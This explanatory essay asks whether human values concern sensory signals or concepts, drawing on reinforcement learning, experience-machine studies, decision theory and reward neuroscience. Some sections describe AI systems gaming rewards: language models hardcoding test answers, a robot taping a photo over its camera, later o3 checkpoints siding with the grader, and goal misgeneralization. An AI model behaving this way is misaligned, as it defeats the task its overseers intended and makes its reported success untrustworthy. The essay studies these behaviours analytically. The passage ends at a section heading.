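# Are human values about concepts or sensory signals, and what follows for specifying reward?

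## What does it mean for a value to be about a signal or about a concept?

The object of a value is the thing that has to be a certain way for a person or a machine to get what it wants. People often want a distant relative to be safe, or an absent friend not to lie about them, and they have no sense organ for either. Yet brains learn in part from simple signals such as sweetness and injury, and engineers train artificial agents with streams of numbers. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers have all asked whether values are about these signals or about the things the signals are evidence for. The question is also practical, because people now write goals for machines and have to choose what terms to write them in.

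### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each time step, the agent receives some information about its situation and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward signal, and is in a new situation. The agent learns to increase the long-run total of these numbers. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a robot that collects empty drink cans. It gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it.

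The reward function is the rule that computes these numbers. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. The can-collecting robot receives no reward on its way back to the charger, but a full battery has a high value because the robot tends to collect cans afterwards. A utility function uses numbers to rank the outcomes an agent aims for. Much of the disagreement about AI goals is about how often this ranking matches the reward the agent receives.

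The word "situation" has been vague so far. The state is how the world is at a moment, including the parts no one observes. An observation is what reaches an agent through its senses or sensors at that moment. Sutton and Barto's basic framework lets the word "state" cover almost anything an agent can know, from raw sensor readings to a symbolic description of the objects in a room. That is useful for building systems, but it blurs the distinction between state and observation, which matters here.

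A richer framework, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), keeps the distinction clear. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) explains that the agent in a POMDP has access only to observations that the state produces, never to the state itself. To explain and predict those observations, the agent needs a world-model, an internal account of what exists and how it behaves. Some quantities in that model are latent variables, which the agent infers but never observes directly. A concept, in the sense used here, is a latent variable (or a cluster of them) that an agent can think about and have preferences about. The agent's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states, given everything it has observed so far. In the definition given in *Neural Value Iteration* (2025), the agent revises those probabilities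 each time it acts and receives a new observation, while the reward depends on the true state and the action. Since the agent cannot observe the true state, it plans with the average reward across possible states, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is.

### A parent and a screen

Suppose a parent downstairs is watching a screen that shows the room where their child is asleep, and wants the child to be safe. The picture on the screen is the parent's observation. The state includes everything going on in the room, even behind the door and inside the wiring. "The child is safe" is a latent variable in the parent's world-model.

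Suppose the parent is 98% confident that the child is safe, and then the screen shows an empty bed. Suppose also that a safe child's bed is empty 5% of the time (during a trip to the bathroom, for example) and that the bed of a child in trouble is empty 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the child is safe is 0.98 × 0.05 divided by (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.50), or about 0.83. If safety counts as 1 and danger as 0, the parent's expected reward has fallen from 0.98 to 0.83 because the image changed the parent's belief about the child's safety, which no camera records.

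So what does the parent value? There are at least four candidates:

- the picture on the screen;
- the parent's belief that the child is safe;
- the child's safety, as the parent conceives it;
- the physical facts underneath, such as the temperature of the room, the gases in the air and the position of the window latch.

On an ordinary night all four occur together, so the parent's behavior reveals little about which one the parent values. Unusual cases can separate them. Suppose someone offers to replace the live feed with a recording of a peaceful night. A parent who valued only the picture should accept. Or suppose a pill produces unshakeable confidence that the child is fine, even with the screen off. It would satisfy a parent who valued only the belief. A parent who values the child's safety has no reason to want either, and will go upstairs when the feed dies, even at the risk of finding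 something frightening.

Going upstairs doesn't prove that the parent cares about more than pictures, though. A parent who cared only about pictures might also go, since a hurt child means worse pictures tomorrow. Any single act like this can be explained in terms of signals if we count signals far enough in the future. The recording and the pill are better tests because they guarantee the signal in advance.

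The parent's concept of the child's safety also differs from the physical facts, though this difference is easier to miss. A complete list of the gases, temperatures and latches in the room would not include whether the child is safe. The parent uses a concept of safety to judge that, and may judge badly. A parent who has never heard of carbon monoxide can have a concept of safety that doesn't explicitly include it. If the gas then leaks in, it is unclear whether the parent's value covered it all along or covered only the dangers the parent could have named. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use the term "pointers problem" for the problem of saying what such a concept corresponds to.

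### What trains an agent, and what the agent aims at

Discussions of reward often confuse the question of which signal trains an agent with the question of what the agent tries to bring about after training. Sweetness and pain helped to train the parent's brain, but it doesn't follow that the parent is seeking sweetness when reaching for the stairs.

Reinforcement learning's usual formulation makes it easy to treat a reward signal and a value as the same thing. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a number the agent receives. De Font Reaulx writes in slides from 2026 that reward in the standard model "teaches and is the target". He contrasts this with a model in which a reward signal is an observation that gives evidence about an underlying value the agent never sees directly. Other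 evidence can then also change the agent's estimate of that value. For example, someone who wants a donut wants it less after reading "600 calories", without having tasted anything.

A simple video game shows how training and aim can separate. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels of CoinRun, where the task is to reach a coin. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The reward function was never wrong, since the coin was the intended goal from start to finish. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result and then varied the training. Once the coin could appear anywhere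 in the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to find it wherever it was. It took a modest amount of variety to separate the two candidate goals. (Whether a small network "aims" at anything is partly a manner of speaking. What the experiment establishes is which feature of the level its behaviour follows.)

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents do not by default end up pursuing the reward signal itself. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and those computations are mostly about the task. He defends the claim in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He argues that language models that write a software test's expected answers directly into their code are gaming a task specification, which is different from wanting the reward signal for its own sake. He does withdraw his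 earlier argument that a system early in training knows nothing about reward and so has no reward-directed thoughts for training to strengthen, since language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

Newer evidence makes that concession look important. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader (whatever scores the model's output) rewards one coding style while an opposing authority, such as the user or the developer, wants the other. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. A model indifferent to the grader should not side with it in both cases. The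 later versions sided with the grader more than the early ones did. On two honesty tests, the late version's behavior depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

This result comes from one training run of one model, and the measurement does not distinguish pursuing the grader's approval for its own sake from pursuing it as a means to something else. It also does not show that the model pursues a raw number. The model had to infer the grader's preferences from documents, so those preferences were a latent variable in its world-model. This suggests that even an agent that seeks reward may value it as a concept rather than as a signal.

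### Why it matters to anyone who writes a reward

An engineer who wants a robot to look after a child has to choose an input for the reward function. If the input is the camera picture, the robot can score perfectly by taping a photograph of a sleeping child over the lens. Researchers call this wireheading, which means raising the reward signal without bringing about what the signal should indicate. If the input is the child's safety, the engineer has to specify how to compute it. The engineer may at least have better information than the robot, for example by standing in the child's room during training. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates the designer, who holds the preferences, from the agent, which receives the reward, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does.

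Sutton and Barto warn that rewards must indicate what the designer wants accomplished and should leave out advice on how to accomplish it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture pieces but lose the game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which designers gave an agent reward for reaching intermediate targets, and it learned to circle its goal indefinitely, collecting reward without finishing. It is reasonable to want to use such rewards, since frequent small rewards speed up learning. Rewarding a reassuring picture is a similar shortcut, because the picture is how one ordinarily finds out about the child and is far easier to score.

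The CoinRun result adds a second difficulty, because an engineer could reward the right thing and still get a robot that pursues something else, if the two always occurred together in training.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report that 79% of the AI alignment papers they reviewed neither define nor describe values. They started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. By their count, 82% of the 94 use preferences as a stand-in for values, compared with 9% that work from principles, and 87% use some form of utility maximization.

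The exact percentages deserve less trust than the broad finding, which probably holds at least for the literature on training with human feedback. All four starting papers concern training on human feedback, mostly on people's comparisons between outputs, so a sample of papers that cite them was bound to lean towards preferences. Smart and colleagues find the utility figure unsurprising for that reason. The headline 79% also depends on judging whether a paper defines value, which the annotators found hard. Pairs of them agreed 75% of the time, with a kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) of only 0.22. They agreed better on preferences versus principles, at 86% and 0.47. The review reports average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures in its table average about 70%.

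Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the use of preferences in alignment "preferentist" and object that preferences fail to capture what human values contain. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes preferences, which depend on a person's current understanding of the options, from values, which it defines as criteria that a person applies in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. The parent, whose criterion is that the child be safe, may prefer a sharp picture to a blurred one but would drop that preference on learning that the sharp picture was a recording.

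None of the thirteen questions Smart and colleagues used to assess each paper covers whether values concern experiences, beliefs or the world, so their review does not show how the field divides on that. But the practice it documents leaves open what the values are about. Suppose a hundred parents compare pairs of pictures and choose the more reassuring one each time. Their choices fit a value about pictures, a value about peace of mind and a value about children equally well, so a system that learns from those choices alone has no data to distinguish the three.

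## Do people want experiences, or want the world to be a certain way?

The recording and the pill are modest versions of a thought experiment that philosophers have argued about since Robert Nozick published it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in 1974. Nozick asked readers whether they should plug into a machine for life if it could give them any experience they desired. They would float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, feeling that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and they would not know about the tank.

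Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The main rival view is the desire-satisfaction theory, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they ever find out.

### The argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine* treats Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation. It runs roughly like this:

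1. If only the feel of a life matters to the person living it, then life in the machine, which feels better, is the better life for that person.
2. Most people would refuse the machine, even after setting aside worries about breakdowns and about anyone they leave behind.
3. The best explanation is that they care about something besides how life feels, such as actually writing the novel.
4. The best explanation of so many people caring about it is that it really does make a life better.

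The argument counts against hedonism about well-being only if all four steps hold, but the first three are enough to learn what people want. The machine provides a person's observations and beliefs without making the world match them, so a refusal to enter it suggests that the person's values are partly about the state of the world.

But accepting the machine would not show that someone wants raw signals, because a person needs the concept of a novel to enjoy believing they wrote one. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, objects that Nozick's machine tests hedonism badly because it offers a rich life of apparent opportunities. When she offered people a machine that supplied only pleasure, they widely rejected it.

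Nozick thought that people want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He also imagined a "result machine" that would make any change in the world its user wanted, and he doubted that this would satisfy people either. A parent might be happy for the machine to keep their child safe, but a novelist usually wants to have written the book themselves. The novelist's desire is still about the world, because who wrote the book is a fact about the world.

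### Asking people who are already inside

Felipe De Brigard doubted the third step, and in a 2010 paper he reversed the scenario. A stranger tells you that your brain was plugged into an experience machine by mistake and that your whole life has been a computer program. You can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or "you can go back to your real life" (quoted in Ross 2022, *A Response to The Experience Machine*).

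De Brigard gave this story to undergraduates with no background in philosophy, 24 for each version. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives. When Mr. Smith told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% chose reality (a difference of one student), and when he told them they were in a maximum security prison, 13% did. Students who valued reality above everything should have chosen it in all three versions, and those who valued pleasure above everything should have chosen it in the Monaco version, but half the students given that version did not.

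De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are. In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) had documented this bias in experiments and in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programs. Nozick's readers and many of De Brigard's students want to stay where they start, which is reality for the readers and the machine for the students. When Mr. Smith added that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59% of the students stayed. In the later chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

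Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replies that De Brigard's scenario makes the machine the status quo, so the bias now favors the machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to design a scenario that favored neither side. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) chose reality, but about a third of the 66 gave reasons that ignored the rules of the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction.

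Weijers's preferred scenario concerns a stranger named Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Students judged what was best for Boris himself by ticking either "Boris should choose the Experience Machine life" or "Boris should choose the real life." Only about 45% of 77 students chose the real life.

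That is roughly 40 percentage points below the figure for Nozick's scenario, but status quo bias explains only part of the drop. In slides for a 2018 workshop, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant factors from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving Boris an even split between the two lives. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, so the bias might account for 24 points. If so, and if the effects add up, 60% would still choose reality without the bias, down from 84%.

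The literature sometimes makes the bias look larger than this by comparing the 84% who refuse to enter the machine with the 13% who agree to leave it. The 13% comes from the prison version. When De Brigard's students knew nothing about the life outside, 54% agreed to leave.

### What people hold on to

Basil Smith raised a different objection in 2011. Leaving De Brigard's machine means losing everyone you know, so students who stayed may have been attached to their relationships rather than to the status quo. Weijers followed this up with American participants recruited online. When he offered 140 of them a permanent place in a machine, 58% said it was best for them to stay out. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines and would never be in contact again. Only 32% of this group said it was best for them to stay out.

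These figures come from workshop slides and deserve less weight than published results, but they suggest that much of the appeal of "reality" is the particular people in it. This counts against hedonism, because the machine supplied enhanced versions of those same people and participants apparently did not see them as full replacements.

Rowland noticed that Weijers's Boris also faces a trade-off. The machine life is much more fun, so someone could think that reality matters and still advise Boris to choose the machine. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy and presented it to 81 people online. Seventy-three (90%) chose the real life. Of the eight who didn't, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

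The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection and asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If participants had been indifferent, they should also have split about evenly between the boxes. But Boris lost nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who gave reality very little weight would have picked it. Rowland's result and Weijers's are compatible if nearly everyone cares somewhat about reality and about half of people would give it up for enough pleasure.

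Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. The share of people who refused fell from 71% for the machine to 47% for the pill. A pill is more familiar than a tank, which may explain some of the difference, but we would also expect this result if people wanted to stay in contact with the world.

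### What the hedonist can say

Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people who refuse the experience machine are still pursuing pleasure. In his view, pleasure shapes how every desire forms, so we want real friends and real achievements because they have usually felt good, and we go on wanting them even in the rare case where a fake would feel better.

A hedonist may be right about where desires come from. But an agent can pursue something other than what it was rewarded for, as in CoinRun, so pleasure can help form a desire for something other than pleasure. Someone who understands the offer of a more pleasant life and refuses it is choosing the less pleasant one, so the hedonist has to assume that an unconscious desire for pleasure drives the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such desires unproven.

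A weaker and more plausible hedonist answer is that some people may refuse the original offer because the thought of climbing into a tank forever upsets them. People often avoid a small distress now even if they lose a larger benefit later, as when they put off going to the dentist. Nozick told his readers to disregard their distress about the tank, but they may not be able to. This answer explains Rowland's results much less well, because his participants were deciding whether to send someone else into the tank.

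Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer instead attribute the preference for a real life over a simulated one to moral judgment. Only a real novelist gives the world a novel, so we may be rating the real life as morally better when the question was which life is better for the person living it. Participants do bring in morality, as when a philosopher in Guido Löhr's 2018 study answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

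Such an answer breaks the rules in a debate about well-being. But it is some of the best evidence in these studies of what people want, because the philosopher wants the husband and son to be all right. When experimenters tell participants to ignore their families, they exclude many of the preferences that are most clearly about the world.

### Strangers, and events after death

We can test hedonism as an account of what people want by looking at preferences whose satisfaction they never experience. Suppose a woman pays for a well in a country she will never visit. A hedonist can say she is paying for a warm feeling, but it is hard to see why news of the well would give her one unless she already cared whether people there had water. Joseph Butler made this point about pleasure and desire in 1726.

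The donor's feeling may not match the facts. The charity could build the well while she wrongly believes that someone stole the money, or someone could steal the money while she believes that there is a well. If she wants only the feeling, she should prefer the second case, but most donors probably wouldn't.

An economics experiment comes close to this test. In Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, participants made choices on behalf of other people when those people held false beliefs. Of the participants, 42% treated the person's welfare as independent of beliefs, 22% treated it as depending entirely on them, and 29% cared about both. About seven in ten therefore gave some weight to the facts and about half gave some weight to beliefs, so neither a pure experience theory nor a pure world theory describes the whole group.

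It is even harder for the hedonist to explain why people write wills and pay for life insurance, since they won't experience what happens after they die. The hedonist can reply that a policy brings peace of mind today, but a convincing forgery would do the same for less money. A parent who wanted only to feel reassured wouldn't object to buying the forgery and forgetting that it was fake.

The hedonist can explain this desire as a habit. Protecting their children has felt good to parents for years, so they also want the children protected after they themselves have died and can feel nothing. This is quite a believable account of how the desire arose, and the details of dopamine and innate rewards may support it. But a hedonist who gives this account concedes that parents now want their children to be provided for.

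None of this shows that the well makes the donor's life go better, or that the insurance payment makes the parent's life go better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what may be a fatal disease and wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers much later, and Parfit never hears about it. Parfit found it implausible that the recovery was good for Parfit himself. His example is a problem for desire-satisfaction theories that count every desire towards well-being, but he takes for granted that he wanted the stranger to be cured.

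People's judgments about whether events they never experience can affect their well-being are inconsistent. Weijers reports that people without philosophical training answer confidently when he asks whether such an event can make their lives worse, but often contradict themselves when he then asks about an insult behind their backs that never affects them.

### What choice theorists take preferences to be about

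Economists and decision theorists must say what a preference ranks before they can model it mathematically. Their answers allow for both hedonism and opposing views, but all start from options that someone has already described.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage separates states of the world from consequences, which are whatever the person cares about. An act assigns a consequence to each state. If a person's preferences among acts obey Savage's axioms, we can represent them with probabilities P and utilities u, so that the person prefers the act f with the higher value of

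Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s and f(s) is the consequence of the act in that state.

In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Savage lists the consequence of throwing it away as a five-egg omelet if the egg is rotten, and as a five-egg omelet and one good egg destroyed if it is good. The cook eats the same omelet either way and need never learn which consequence occurred. Savage's axioms would also permit listing only what the cook sees and tastes, which would make the two entries identical.

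Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), treats preferences as rankings of propositions, such as "the child is safe." The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways it could be true:

des(A) = Σ P(w | A) × des(w),

where each w is a complete way things could be and P(w | A) is its probability if A is true.

For the parent watching the screen, "the bed is empty" has a desirability of about 0.83, which is the probability of safety calculated earlier, and "the child is in bed" has a desirability of about 0.99. The parent prefers one picture to the other only because of what each implies about the child. A hedonist can use the same formula by making des depend only on how people feel.

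In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966), Kelvin Lancaster similarly argues that people want goods for their characteristics. A meal has nutritional and aesthetic characteristics, and a dinner party may have intellectual ones too. If x lists the amount of each good and the matrix B lists how much of each characteristic a unit of each good contains, then z = Bx gives the total amount of each characteristic. The consumer's utility depends on z. This lets an economist predict demand for a new product from the characteristics it shares with old ones, if the chosen characteristics are the ones buyers care about.

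Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2013) also allow the relevant properties to change. At any time, only some properties of the options motivate a person, and she compares two options by comparing the sets of motivating properties each has. Suppose a shopper has always known that the cheap eggs come from caged hens and has bought them for the price. One day the cages start to matter to her, and she switches to other eggs, even though she has learned nothing new about the cheap ones and they taste the same as before.

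So each theory needs someone to decide which differences between options count. "One good egg destroyed," "safe," "nutritious" and "from caged hens" are concepts, and three of the four theories' examples depend on something the person need not sense. Much of each theory's explanation also comes from how the options are described, since a theorist who can redescribe them freely can make almost any behavior look consistent.

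### What a ranking leaves out

The dependence on descriptions helps explain why *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects preferences as a model of values. One of its objections is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences records the result and omits what produced it. The paper particularly emphasizes thick evaluative concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Calling an action "cruel", for example, says something about what a person did and also condemns it. Knowing only that someone ranked that action below another would tell you neither.

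The paper's other main objection is that a utility function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes must be either equal or ranked. Someone choosing between a career abroad and staying near an aging parent may have no common scale for weighing the two. An observer who infers one from the final decision may make the person's values look more precise than they were.

A decision theorist could reply that utilities only summarize a pattern of choices and were never meant to capture a person's reasons. That is a fair defense of Savage and Jeffrey. Dietrich and List go further and build motivating reasons into the theory. The objection is more damaging to anyone who collects choices, fits a single number to each outcome and treats the numbers as the person's values. (The paper describes its arguments as brief and does not claim to settle any one thesis.)

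The reasons missing from a preference ranking matter most when a new option appears. Suppose two people always choose herbal tea over coffee in the evening, one because coffee keeps her awake and the other because he dislikes the taste. They rank the two drinks identically, but if someone offers decaf, she might choose it while he would probably still choose tea.

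## How does a brain trained by simple signals come to want things it cannot sense?

The hedonist's claim that people buy life insurance out of habit needs a mechanism. Neuroscientists have a good candidate for part of it, a learning rule that spreads value from a reward to whatever tends to come before it. But the rule doesn't specify what the reward is, and theorists disagree about what serves as reward in a person.

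### How value spreads

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, adjusts the value function a little after every step. Suppose an agent leaves situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. The rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α × δ, where δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is the agent's estimate of future reward from state s. The discount factor γ makes later reward count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The error δ is the difference between what the agent expects after a step and what it expected before.

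*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets some cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth 1, α is 0.2, γ is 1, and every value starts at 0. The first time, the error δ is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the sound rises to 0.2. The second time, δ is 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the value rises to 0.36. After many repetitions, the value is close to 1 and the error is close to 0, because the cheese is no longer a surprise.

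Suppose that, after those first two pieces of cheese, a light starts to come on before the sound. No cheese arrives between the light and the sound, but δ is still 0 + 0.36 − 0 = 0.36, so the light gets a value of 0.072. Money can become valuable to a person in the same way, through what it leads to.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. When juice arrived without warning, the neurons fired in a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the cue and barely responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. Dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and movement, so the match is imperfect, but it is close enough to have made TD learning a standard model of how brains learn from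 reward.

Under the TD learning rule, the value function V can take an agent's inferred beliefs as input, not only what it senses. A parent in a quiet room can therefore assign a low value to "my child is probably in danger." But V is still an estimate of future reward r. If TD learning fully explains how people come to value things, the parent values the child's safety for the reward it will bring.

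### Fixed signals

Nativists hold that r consists of signals fixed by evolution. In their view, high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm trigger these signals, and everything else has value only through its links to those things. This suits TD learning, which needs a stable number to learn from. The list of innate rewards may also be longer than these examples suggest. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) cites evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and shared attention with adults, and that young children often pursue novelty even when it brings them nothing else.

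The main objection to nativism is that it reduces science, love and greatness to means of collecting innate signals. It also seems to make wireheading desirable, because anyone really after the signals should want a button that produces them. De Font-Reaulx points out that we treat compulsive doomscrolling as a disorder and can resist it when we think about it.

Turner argues that a reward can train an artificial agent without becoming its aim, and a nativist can say the same about people. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes nativism a theory of how people learn, so we would still need a theory of what they end up aiming at.

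Rats can keep working for something after the original reason has gone. In a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, which Rigoli describes, rats first learned that a neutral cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and puts them off it. The rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself and that learning can therefore add new entries to the reward function.

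That conclusion seems too strong to me to draw from this one experiment, because TD learning predicts the same behavior with the reward function unchanged. The rats had stored a high value for the cue before they became ill, and nothing had happened since to lower it. Pressing the lever therefore gives a positive TD error, 0 + V(cue) − V(lever), and the rats learn to press. The two explanations predict different behavior only later, as the cue keeps arriving without food. A stored value should then fade, whereas a cue that had become a reward in its own right should keep motivating the rats. On either explanation, the rats work for something that no longer leads to anything they want, which is what the hedonist's account of life insurance requires.

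### Goals as rewards

The rival answer is that people's own goals determine what counts as reward. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, begin with what they call the reward paradox. An agent playing a video game receives its points through a dedicated channel, but an animal in nature has no such channel. It gets the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and its brain has to work out what these are worth. A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. A fixed table that converts tastes into numbers can be adjusted for hunger, but it is harder to see how to adjust it for the vegetarian's principles.

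Their solution extends an old theory of hunger and thirst. The brain has a desired level, or setpoint, for each need, and reward is progress towards the setpoints. If d is the distance between an animal's present condition and its setpoints, then

reward = d before the step − d after the step.

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its straight-line distance from the setpoints is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water reduces this to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to √(4² + 2²), or about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. So the animal should drink first, and food becomes the better option once it is shorter of food than of water.

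Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also form setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth. A student choosing a career can't search every possible future for the most rewarding one, so she adopts a goal, such as becoming a lawyer. A good exam result is then rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. A parent could have "the child is safe" as a setpoint in the same way. But the brain can only use the parent's beliefs to judge how close that setpoint is, so a false report of safety, if believed, would produce the same reward as a true one.

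Some brain-imaging evidence fits this picture. In one of Juechems's experiments, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. Juechems and Summerfield treat the result as preliminary because the animals were converted into money at the end.

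Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated goals from rewards by asking people to pick sometimes the best option and sometimes the worst. In earlier experiments, the most rewarding option had always been the right answer. When the two were separated, people's choices and brain activity depended more on how well an option fitted the task than on how rewarding it was. A separate signal still tracked expected reward.

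### A picture that works like a reward

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, tested a more extreme case. They took abstract fractal images that meant nothing to the participants and made one the goal. Participants then learned by trial and error, with the images as feedback instead of points. The goal images produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits, and activity in the prefrontal cortex appeared to help shape those signals. The brain scans measured blood flow, so the evidence about dopamine is indirect. In the dorsomedial striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, the error signal for goal images did not reach statistical significance.

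In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins report two behavioral follow-ups. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks a correct answer earned "+1", and in others it earned a fractal that the experimenters had just labeled "Goal".

| | Participants analyzed | Correct with points | Correct with goal images |
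|---|---|---|---|
| New goal image on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same goal image throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

A single instruction was enough for participants to learn from a meaningless picture, with accuracy above the roughly 33% expected from guessing. They learned less well from pictures than from points, but most of that gap disappeared when they no longer had to memorize a new target on each trial. The rest may reflect weaker motivation, since participants said getting a goal image felt less rewarding than getting a point. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) replicated the basic finding that people can learn from such images.

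These experiments are evidence against a nativist view that only innate rewards and long-familiar cues for them can drive learning. They are weaker evidence that people want the pictures for their own sake. Rigoli makes the general point that people following an experimenter's instructions may be trying to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. Participants could also tell from the fractal that they had pressed the right key, and being right may already have been rewarding. So the concept "this is the goal" can determine which sights act as rewards, but people might still pursue that goal because of older motives.

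### Where the goals come from

The goal-based view does not explain where goals come from. If a result is rewarding because it serves a goal, it is circular to say that people choose goals for their rewards. Juechems and Summerfield accept this and admit that they do not know how people arrive at goals. They suggest that simple needs may give rise to more complex goals and that friends and advertisers supply others.

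*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly et al., 2014) proposes that people evaluate things differently before and after they commit to a goal. While choosing, they weigh costs and benefits carefully. Afterwards, they care mostly about progress towards the goal. That would explain why the law student keeps studying through a dull semester, and why people sometimes finish projects they should have dropped. But it doesn't explain how she came to value the benefits she weighed at the beginning.

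De Font-Reaulx makes the same objection in terms of learning. If people learn their ultimate goals, something must determine whether the learning is going well, but on this view ultimate goals were supposed to do that. He adds that wanting to prove a famous mathematical conjecture and wanting calories seem to play very different roles in the mind, so it is odd to treat both as the same kind of reward.

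Another problem is that setpoints do not fully explain even eating. Animals keep eating after an experimenter puts food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield concede that liking alone drives some behavior.

### Why genes can't name the goal

A simple explanation would be that genes supply the goals directly. For example, evolution would presumably favor parents who want their children to be safe, so perhaps the genome hardwires that desire.

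Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the genome can't directly specify values about concepts people learn. His argument starts from a problem in AI research, which is that after a neural network has learned to recognize trees, researchers have trouble finding where it represents them. The genome would have to solve the same problem before any learning happens. A child forms the concept of death from stories, funerals and dead insects, and the neurons that end up encoding it depend on that history. To contain the instruction "when the neurons for death are active, feel fear", the genome would have to specify which neurons those will be. Turner infers that a great many human values cannot be hardcoded and must instead arise from things the genome can specify, such as responses to particular sensations and the general layout of the brain.

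Turner argues that the wiring would be hard, but doesn't prove it impossible. Brains are also more predictable than the argument might suggest. The area that specializes in faces is in roughly the same place in most people, so genes could encode roughly where certain concepts will form. Encoding a location for "my children will have enough money after I die" would be much harder. I think Turner's argument is convincing for concepts like that one and much less so for faces, snakes or the smell of rotten meat.

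### Simple detectors and learned concepts

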